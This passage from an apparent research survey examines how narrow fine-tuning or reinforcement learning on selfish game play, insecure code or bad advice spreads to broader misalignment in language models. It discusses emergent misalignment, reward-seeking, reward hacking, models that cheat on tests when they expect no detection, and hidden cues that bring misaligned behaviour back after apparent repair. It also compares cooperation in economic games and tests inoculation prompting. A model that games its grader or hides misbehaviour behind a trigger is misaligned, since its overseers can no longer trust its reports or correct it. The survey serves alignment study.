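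The format of the examples also mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, models trained on the code were much less misaligned on ordinary questions. Such changes of format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average.

One test of the persona explanation compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models merely put into an evil role, either by an instruction to be evil or by eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance from the insecure code and evil.

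| | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| With an instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| With eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Telling a model to play a role usually didn't produce the same pattern as fine-tuning. With Olmo, however, an instruction to be evil produced almost exactly the same correlation as the training. Even without that exception, the comparison would rule out only the version of the persona explanation in which the new character appears equally in every answer. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation. Fine-tuning might make an evil character more likely to appear when a question resembles the training questions, in which case both explanations would be right.

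A different experiment is stronger evidence against the idea of a single evil character. A model's misalignment often corresponds to a particular direction in its internal activity, and removing that direction makes the model behave better. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, this cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. But removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised misaligned answers to 15.3 percent. Evidently, misalignment can take quite different internal forms in two models, even if they started out identical.

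If the distance explanation holds for selfish play, training on payoff tables should change a model's behaviour more in a trust game than in a conversation about a difficult colleague. Training on advice should affect more of the model's everyday use than training on tables of numbers, because most users ask questions in ordinary language. A company that trains a bargaining adviser on chat transcripts would then have more reason to worry than one that trains an agent to pick between options A and B.

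This also makes fading harder to interpret. If an effect is strong in similar games and weak elsewhere, the model may have learned a strategy for one kind of problem, or its general behaviour may have changed. The hostile answers that followed training on insecure code also faded with distance from the training task, and they were not a coding strategy. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to look at what the model does in the nearby cases, such as whether it also insults its partner or recommends cheating.

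Li and colleagues found that adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of eight questions could change a model's average evil rating by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance didn't predict these changes. A dictator game with one fixed wording could therefore give a badly misleading result, and a small change in giving after selfish training means little unless it appears across many wordings. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether distance matters in the same way for models rewarded for their own points.

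### Traits that rise with the reward

In reinforcement learning, a trait can become more common without being rewarded if it tends to appear in the answers that are. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 for evolution. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. The average level of the trait, T, changes by

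ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if the answers that become more likely have more of the trait than average. The second term is the average change in the trait within each answer, giving more weight to answers that became more likely. This term is zero for any trait visible in the text, because making a rude answer more likely doesn't change how rude it is.

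Suppose a model explains its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of the explanations show contempt for the partner. These figures are invented.

| | Defecting answers | Cooperating answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers before training | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of answers after training | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| ω | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Show contempt | 30% | 10% | 20% before, 28% after |

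The reward depends only on points scored in the game, but contempt rises by 8 percentage points because it is more common in answers that defect. If the model gave only its move, training would have no contemptuous explanations to reinforce. A developer who wants a model to defect in a game might therefore do less harm by rewarding moves alone than by rewarding moves with free-form reasoning, though the model's internal activity could still change.

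Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely matched this change.

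The models may just have learned that the hints were useful, though the researchers call this sycophancy. A hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following it raises the reward for a model that is poor at arithmetic. Contempt for a partner earns no points, and a trait that only happens to accompany the reward should be easier to avoid than one that helps to earn it.

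The equation also can't predict how far the effects of training will spread to other situations. It exactly describes which traits increased and by how much, but applying it to the dictator game requires already knowing how training on the Prisoner's Dilemma changed the probabilities of answers in the dictator game.

Reinforcement learning can't select a trait that none of the model's answers show, while fine-tuning on written examples doesn't depend on what the model would have tried by itself. This may help explain why, in the OpenAI experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it after reinforcement learning, but not after fine-tuning on written answers. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning has few selfish answers to build on if the model starts out cooperating almost every time, as GPT-4o did for Lu and colleagues.

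### One game or a thousand

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more detailed way to measure the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does it.

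The blog post *Physics of RL* explains the reasoning with a toy model. In each attempt at a task, the model either thinks about the reward or relies on a local habit, such as always choosing the second move. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common, and the model gets better at the approach it uses more. Variety in the training environments matters because practice in one also helps somewhat in others.

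For example, suppose a local habit is useful only in its own game, while a unit of practice at reward-seeking in one game counts as a tenth of a unit in every other game. With one game, the model learns both at the same speed. With 101 games, the local habit still gets one unit of practice in each round of training, but reward-seeking gets 1 + 100 × 0.1, or 11 units. Reward-seeking can then overtake the local habit even if the model rarely used it at first. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more different games this takes.

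This conclusion depends on the toy model's assumptions. The model assumes that getting better at a local habit never helps reward-seeking, which *Physics of RL* describes as an unrealistic assumption. The result also requires reward-seeking to earn more reward on average than competing habits and to transfer at least as well. A commenter on the post argues that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere but isn't reward-seeking, so varied training could simply produce a model with better general skills.

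Tests on real models have given conflicting results. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the conflicting results.

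If the prediction is right, a model that plays only the Prisoner's Dilemma would probably learn little more than when to defect. A model rewarded for its own points in thousands of different games can't rely on one move, and would do better to learn to look for whatever earns the most points. That model should be more likely to act selfishly in a new situation, even though its training was less narrow. This matters because developers are now trying to generate training games automatically.

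But a reward-seeker isn't quite *homo economicus*. In a dictator game without a stated score, it might give half the money away because it predicts that the examiners will reward generosity. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, makes a similar point about programming. A model may refrain from cheating on a test only because it expects the grader to notice. It would presumably cheat if it expected to go undetected. Standard games could therefore make such a model look kinder than it is. Tests that look like ordinary work, with no obvious examiner, would be less prone to this error.

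### Selection inside a model

The persona explanation resembles the selection explanation for economics students, because in both the selfishness was there beforehand. A department that attracts less generous people will have less generous students without changing anyone. Similarly, training that brings out a greedy character the model had already learned makes the model greedier without teaching it anything new about greed.

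The Price equation applies to students as well as to models. Suppose 50 percent of a university's first-year economics students would give to a fund, and some later drop out or change subject. Of those who reach the final year, 40 percent would have given when they started, and 38 percent give now. The first term, the covariance, measures selection and is −10 points. The second term measures the change in the students who stayed and is −2 points. For a visible trait in a model's answers, the second term is always zero, so on this accounting all of a model's training counts as selection.

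That depends on what one counts, though, and the comparison with economics students fails here. Students who leave economics are still elsewhere in the university, as generous as before, but when training suppresses a model's more generous characters, every user gets the same greedier model. Any difference between that model and a copy without the training is an effect of the training, even if the greedy character came from pretraining. Cancelling an economics course would not change students who were already selfish when they enrolled, but a developer who cancels the training on self-interest keeps the more generous model.

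## Comparisons of existing models in cooperation games

In many studies, researchers do no training themselves but give existing models the same games and compare the results, much as Marwell and Ames compared economics students with other people. They have been most interested in reasoning models, which developers train largely by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems. If reasoning models cooperate less, companies may already be producing something like textbook self-interest without training any model on games.

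### Reasoning models that keep the money

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) began with a one-shot public goods game for four players. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when the researchers had it work through the decision in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also more than halved its cooperation.

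GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so part of the fall in cooperation may come from the content of those steps. But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw a similar collapse in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after a plain instruction to reason first.

Li and Shirado then compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies, again with 100 trials for each game.

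| | Average gift as dictator | Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributes to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The dictator gifts look odd beside the other columns, because each dollar given up provides others with $1 in the dictator game and $3 in this public goods game. Yet o1 gave away 42 percent of its money as a dictator and mostly refused to contribute in the public goods game. Indifference to others can't explain this difference. Perhaps o1 expected the other players to contribute nothing, or perhaps it treated the dictator game as a question about fairness and the other two games as textbook problems. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning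 model, shows the same pattern more strongly.

Gifts fell in all three pairs, which low expectations of partners can't explain. But even DeepSeek-R1 gave slightly more than the 24 percent that Ifcher and Zarghamee's students gave before their lesson.

The other three games let players pay to punish or refuse unfair treatment. As bystanders, GPT-4o punished a selfish player in 98 percent of trials and o1 did so in 59 percent. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less in one game and more in the other two.

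Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. GPT-4o gradually cooperated less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation still fell from about 58 percent to below 50. Groups earned less the more copies of o1 they contained, but a company that compared earnings only within a mixed group would pick o1.

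### Free-riders who could be punished

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The prompts didn't give the models a goal.

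| | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
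| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode most of the time. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed about half its tokens, whatever happened. Its average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, so neither is very reliable.

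In the human experiment that inspired this one, people contributed 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. GPT-4o might therefore be less able to sustain cooperation with a partner who keeps free-riding.

### Newer models and different companies

By 2026, ordinary models had come to defect in one-shot games about as often as reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Five almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time but contributed to the public good only about a fifth of the time.

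Tewolde and colleagues conclude that modern models defect with or without reasoning. Their evidence for defection without reasoning comes mainly from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, since they told all the other models to reason first. They also instructed every model to maximise its own points, as Lu and colleagues did when o3-mini and o4-mini defected. These results therefore mainly show that newer models are better at pursuing a selfish goal when given one.

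*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports more varied results from ten-round games. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Four of Anthropic's larger Claude models cooperated about 70 percent of the time. The increase among Google's models suggests that better reasoning does not by itself make models selfish.

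These rates aren't entirely comparable, because the larger models faced only programmed opponents, while most of the smaller ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected, so its average depends heavily on how often its partners cooperate. The two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 percent of the time, and some of the gap between them and Opus may be because their opponents were less cooperative.

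de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave older and newer models the same programmed opponents in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The older models, which didn't reason first, cooperated between 43 and 57 percent of the time. The newer reasoning models cooperated between 52 and 57 percent. They responded strongly to how their opponent played, cooperating 91 percent of the time with a generous one and 18 percent with one that cooperated only often enough to exploit them.

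Companies have since replaced even the newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation rates changed by 50 points within a few model generations at both OpenAI and Google, so the same rates may not hold for newer models.

### What else differs between the models

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o has the same weakness as comparing economics students with other students, because the two models may differ in much besides reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The newer models they tested also had to explain every choice, while the older ones didn't in the main runs, and asking for an explanation can change a model's behaviour.

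A better comparison uses one model and changes only how much it reasons. The games differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Model | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One-shot public goods | 96% | 33% |
| o3-mini | Public goods with sanctions, share contributed | 46% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten-round games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
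| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten-round games | 39–40% | 39–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One-shot dilemmas | Near zero | Near zero |

GPT-4o cooperated when it answered immediately, but much less when it reasoned first. Reasoning made little difference to the three newest models in the table. But a model with its reasoning switched off has still been trained to reason. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, which would explain why models that don't reason also defect.

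Cooperation can also change a lot between versions of a model, for reasons nobody outside the company that made it knows. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation* tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, both with reasoning off, in its game of passing or taking a growing pot. In the version that could end in an equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the larger share from the third turn on. One possible explanation in the paper is that OpenAI had corrected a tendency to please users. If so, GPT-5.1's cooperation may have been a side effect of that tendency.

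### Could mathematics teach selfishness?

Mathematics problems have no second player, so a model gets the same reward for solving them whether or not it takes other people's interests into account. The reward therefore doesn't directly push the model towards selfishness. It could still have an indirect effect by teaching the model to treat any table of numbers, including a table of payoffs, as a problem with one correct answer.

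If that were the whole effect, reasoning models should cooperate whenever cooperating earns them more points, and they do. de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more whatever the opponent did. The reasoning models then cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o sometimes defected because its opponent had just defected, even though defecting earned it fewer points. A kind player and a selfish one would both cooperate in this game, so we can't infer the reasoning models' motives from it, but we can infer that they haven't simply learned to defect.

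The fall in dictator gifts is harder to attribute to calculation, because being able to calculate payoffs doesn't determine which payoffs a dictator prefers. A model used to finding the largest number might assume it should maximise its own money. If so, telling it to look after both players should remove the effect. That instruction would be unlikely to work so easily if the training had changed how much the model cared about others.

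Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test by comparing DeepSeekMath, a model specialised in mathematics, at three stages of its training. In a repeated public goods game where players could see up to 40 past rounds, the model contributed 99 percent of the time after pretraining, 36 percent after fine-tuning and 4 percent after reinforcement learning. This looks like strong evidence that mathematics training reduces cooperation.

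There are several reasons to doubt this, though. Two general-purpose models, SmolLM2 and Tülu 3, also fell from nearly 100 percent to about 38 percent after fine-tuning. The pretrained DeepSeekMath contributed at the same rate however little a contribution returned, so its contributions may not reflect a choice to cooperate. Copies of one model also played each other for 200 rounds, and in games that long a slightly greater tendency to stop contributing can set off escalating retaliation.

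DeepSeekMath didn't act as if it were carefully calculating its payoffs either. In a game about sharing a resource, Liu and colleagues raised the reward for taking too much in four equal steps. After reinforcement learning, the model held back 9 percent of the time at the first step, about 35 percent at the next two and 9 percent again at the last. Neither selfishness nor generosity predicts that pattern. A weaker version had appeared earlier, after fine-tuning, while the pretrained model had shown the opposite pattern. The model may have been reacting to something superficial, such as how the numbers looked.

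Training unrelated to mathematics can also change cooperation substantially. Contributions by another model, Zephyr, rose from 54 to 89 percent when its developers trained it on preferences between answers. Mathematics training may therefore have some effect on cooperation, but one specialised model is weak evidence that it teaches selfishness.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether selfish models would cooperate under different rules. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator gives that person 2 points, the lone defector ends up with 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating.

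| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Ann defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ann now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Ben does, so the contract removes the dilemma without making either of them care more about the other.

A mediator instead chooses for any player who hands over the decision. Ann and Ben know its rule in advance: it cooperates if both have handed over their decisions and defects if only one has. If Ben hands over his decision, Ann gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by choosing for herself. If Ben keeps his decision, Ann does no worse by using the mediator, because it defects for her, as a selfish player would have done anyway.

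In the experiment, the models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. Other versions repeated the game with the same partner or gave the models new partners and a record of those partners' past behaviour. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

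| | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so they were cooperating for selfish reasons. The simulation suggests that much of the remaining shortfall came from models that couldn't work out the best move. GPT-4o was the most generous model without any added rule, but with a mediator it captured only 24 percent of the possible gain.

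The models handled reputation poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and they also cooperated less when future rounds were more likely. This is a practical problem because agents on the open internet will often meet strangers. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and the small websites that crawlers overload have no contract with the crawlers' owners.

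### Recognising the game

A model that defects may only be repeating the textbook answer. To make that less likely, de Melo and colleagues disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between Project Green and Project Blue, without calling the moves cooperation and defection. The reasoning models still explained their choices as "tit-for-tat". Models may therefore still recognise the game when the names are removed, even if they no longer react to the word "cooperate".

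Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also presented their public goods game as a story to two of the models. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, which suggests the difference between them didn't depend on one prompt.

Other changes in wording have had much larger effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with the same assigned character. The copies cooperated 98 percent of the time when the prompt stated the character plainly, but 23 percent of the time when it used a more descriptive style. Against programmed opponents, the same change in style changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so the two copies seem to have magnified each other's reactions.

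Ye and colleagues also described the game in neutral, moral and risk-related terms. The largest difference between any two versions was 19 points for GPT-5.2, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Gemini difference could easily be due to chance. Moral wording therefore seems to have a limited effect. However, the 75-point effect of describing a character differently is larger than most of the gaps between different companies' models, so a ranking based on one prompt could change with a different prompt.

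Some models may not understand the game. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation*, GPT-5.4 Nano nearly always took the money at once, as a selfish player would, but it passed a comprehension test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time. The models' Social Value Orientation scores also changed with the prompt and the order of the answers, so a small shift in a model's score after selfish training would be weak evidence that its preferences had changed.

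### From games to ordinary work

Li and Shirado cite research showing that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others and to be more helpful in everyday life. Researchers can't assume this holds for models. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half its money in the Dictator Game but almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the cross-provider study, models that cooperated 70 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't consistently demand less when bargaining over money.

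Cooperation in one-shot games is also a poor guide to cooperation in repeated games. The same models that defected almost every time in *CoopEval*'s one-shot dilemmas often cooperated when they expected to meet again. Liu and colleagues tested a game in which one player must volunteer to pay for something everyone enjoys. The final versions of their models volunteered slightly more often than the fine-tuned versions in one-shot games, but 7 points less often in repeated games.

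Even the average cooperation rate over a long game can leave out behavior that matters to a business. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 cooperated at almost the same rate overall in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, but against a generous opponent in the last round, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. If that carried over to purchasing, the two agents would treat a supplier alike until the final order, when GPT-5.2 would try to avoid paying and Claude would not.

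There is some evidence linking models' behavior in games to real tasks. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens reporting that models' cooperative profiles predict how well they perform as teams in scientific workflows. But the members of a team share a goal, as in the *MARSHAL* tests, so this is weaker evidence about tasks where an agent can gain at someone else's expense. Researchers could test such tasks by giving the models from these comparisons a shared server with limited capacity, or a negotiation in which the other side has made a costly mistake, and checking whether the ones that defect in games also take more than their share.

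## Experiments that try to prevent or reverse the spread

A company may want a model that bargains hard without becoming less honest or generous in its other work. Researchers have tried several ways to keep one effect of fine-tuning while blocking another. Their experiments also provide evidence about what causes the spread. If two copies of a model learn identical selfish answers but only one becomes selfish elsewhere, some other difference in their training must have contributed.

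### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The easiest method, inoculation prompting, changes only the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach it to use capitals but not Spanish, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. After training, they gave the model ordinary requests without that instruction, and it replied in English, often in capitals. A copy trained without the instruction learned to do both.

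Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Similarly, in a choice between two moves, a training example pushes the model towards the example's move with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that move. If a model defects 5 percent of the time by default and 90 percent when told to be selfish, the push from an example of defection is proportional to 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it.

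The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, a placebo prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not help, so the prompt had to describe what was wrong with the answers. Since only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that the broad effects depend on what the answers imply about whoever gives them.

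In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, hostile replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. The prompts that worked best were usually those that most strongly produced the behaviour before training, which gives developers a way to choose a prompt. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct protected it against flattery much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

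### An inoculation for selfish play

The added sentence for selfish play could be "In this exercise, play as a pure payoff maximiser." No published experiment appears to have tested this. A researcher could train three copies of a model on the same selfish moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then have each play a dictator game with no stated goal.

| Sentence added to the training prompts | Expected gifts if inoculation works |
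|---|---|
| None | Fall |
| "In this exercise, play as a pure payoff maximiser." | Stay near the original level |
| "In this exercise, you will play against another player." | Fall |

If only the second copy stayed generous, selfishness would probably be spreading because of what unexplained selfish moves imply about the player. If all three became equally stingy, practising selfish moves would be enough to cause the spread, whatever reason the prompt gave.

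Lu and colleagues came close to this experiment by accident. Their worked solutions included an instruction to maximise one's own payoff, which was a kind of inoculation. But their game tests, including the trust game, gave the selfish model a similar instruction. The model might have returned much more money in the trust game if the prompt had not specified a goal.

The sentence may also work better on some models than others. By Wichers and colleagues' rule, it should protect GPT-4o only weakly, because GPT-4o kept cooperating when told to be selfish. It should work better on o3-mini and o4-mini, which readily followed such instructions, but those models would also have little left to learn from selfish training. The rule has exceptions, though. The prompts protected one model that hadn't cheated in response to any of them before training.

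### Behaviour that returns with a cue

A model that passes ordinary tests after one of these treatments may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and giving an acceptable reason for the bad answers. They asked each model the usual questions, on subjects such as making money quickly, with and without a cue from its training. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

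| Model and training | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing helpful chat into the training data hid the problem almost completely but didn't remove it. Training on helpful chat afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.4 percent, compared with zero for the original model. Most developers would call that a successful repair. This result fits an earlier OpenAI finding that a small amount of good data can realign a misaligned model.

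The last row shows that a legitimate purpose doesn't always prevent the wider change, so the resemblance between requested selfish solutions and insecure code written for a class is less reassuring. The result varies by model, though. After the same training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with the teaching cue.

An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to suppress. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. When the prompt was present, the inoculated models did so nearly every time, and some did so even when instructed never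 to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a second inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt brought the persona back.

If selfish training behaves the same way, the sentence about a pure payoff maximiser could become a cue for selfish behaviour, and so could an instruction to play fairly that shares some of its words. The forum post *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that varying the wording of the inoculation prompt during training makes a model depend less on the exact words, but also lets more of the unwanted behaviour through.

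Models that learn from their own answers may be less vulnerable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped in a similar experiment. Reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent there. This result is encouraging for models rewarded for their own payoff, although the researchers tested inoculation on reward hacking and evaluated the models without the inoculation prompt.

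### Clean data that strengthens the cue

Adding good examples to the training data can strengthen the effect of bad ones, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a Qwen model to speak only German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

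The same thing happened, more weakly, with reward hacking. A Qwen model trained only on inoculated examples of cheating gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under the inoculation prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3 percent. The rate rose to 15.7 percent when 80 percent of the training examples were honest answers to similar tasks, shown without the inoculation prompt. The rate under a normal prompt hardly changed. Mixing in maths word problems instead had no such effect, so the honest examples had to resemble the cheating ones.

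Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the bad examples, the task and the cue always appear together, so training can attribute the behaviour to either, and the task is the easier one to use. Similar examples without the cue or the behaviour rule out the task. In the regression, the share of the behaviour that the cue brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean ones resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the cue. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 bad examples, these values give:

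| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 5,000 similar ones | 63% |
| 100,000 similar ones | 76% |
| 100,000 unrelated ones | 3% |

The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but the experiments used small models. The regression also doesn't explain why a very large number of bad examples sometimes work without any clean ones.

A developer could easily produce this contrast with games. Suppose half the training examples show selfish moves with the sentence about payoff maximisers, and half show fair moves without it. The model should learn to play selfishly when it sees the sentence, which may be what the developer wants. But the sentence could also bring out lying, or a vaguer phrase, such as "maximise profit", could have the same effect. Testing a model trained only on the selfish half could miss these problems, because they may appear only when the fair half is added.

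### Testing for selfishness behind a cue

A model trained on selfish play therefore needs tests both with and without reminders of its training. The reminder shouldn't ask for selfishness, because the model may then give a selfish answer just to follow the instruction. A table of payoffs, the training game's labels or an instruction to play fairly would work better. The original model needs the same tests, because wording can change behaviour without any training, as it did when people played a game under the names Wall Street and Community. These invented figures show average gifts out of ten coins in a dictator game.

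| | Plain wording | Written as a payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 4 |
| After selfish training | 5 | 1 |

The payoff table alone lowers gifts by one coin. Selfish training lowers them by three more, but only when the table is shown, so a researcher who used only the plain wording would conclude that nothing had spread.

Experiments could vary the cues as Ye and colleagues do in their prompts. One prompt names the Prisoner's Dilemma and its usual moves. Another has the same payoffs but presents the choice as one between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. Both include an instruction to maximise points, which a test for spread should remove. The test should also include tasks with nothing to divide, such as admitting a mistake to a user after a discussion of payoffs.

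### Rewarding good conduct in one field

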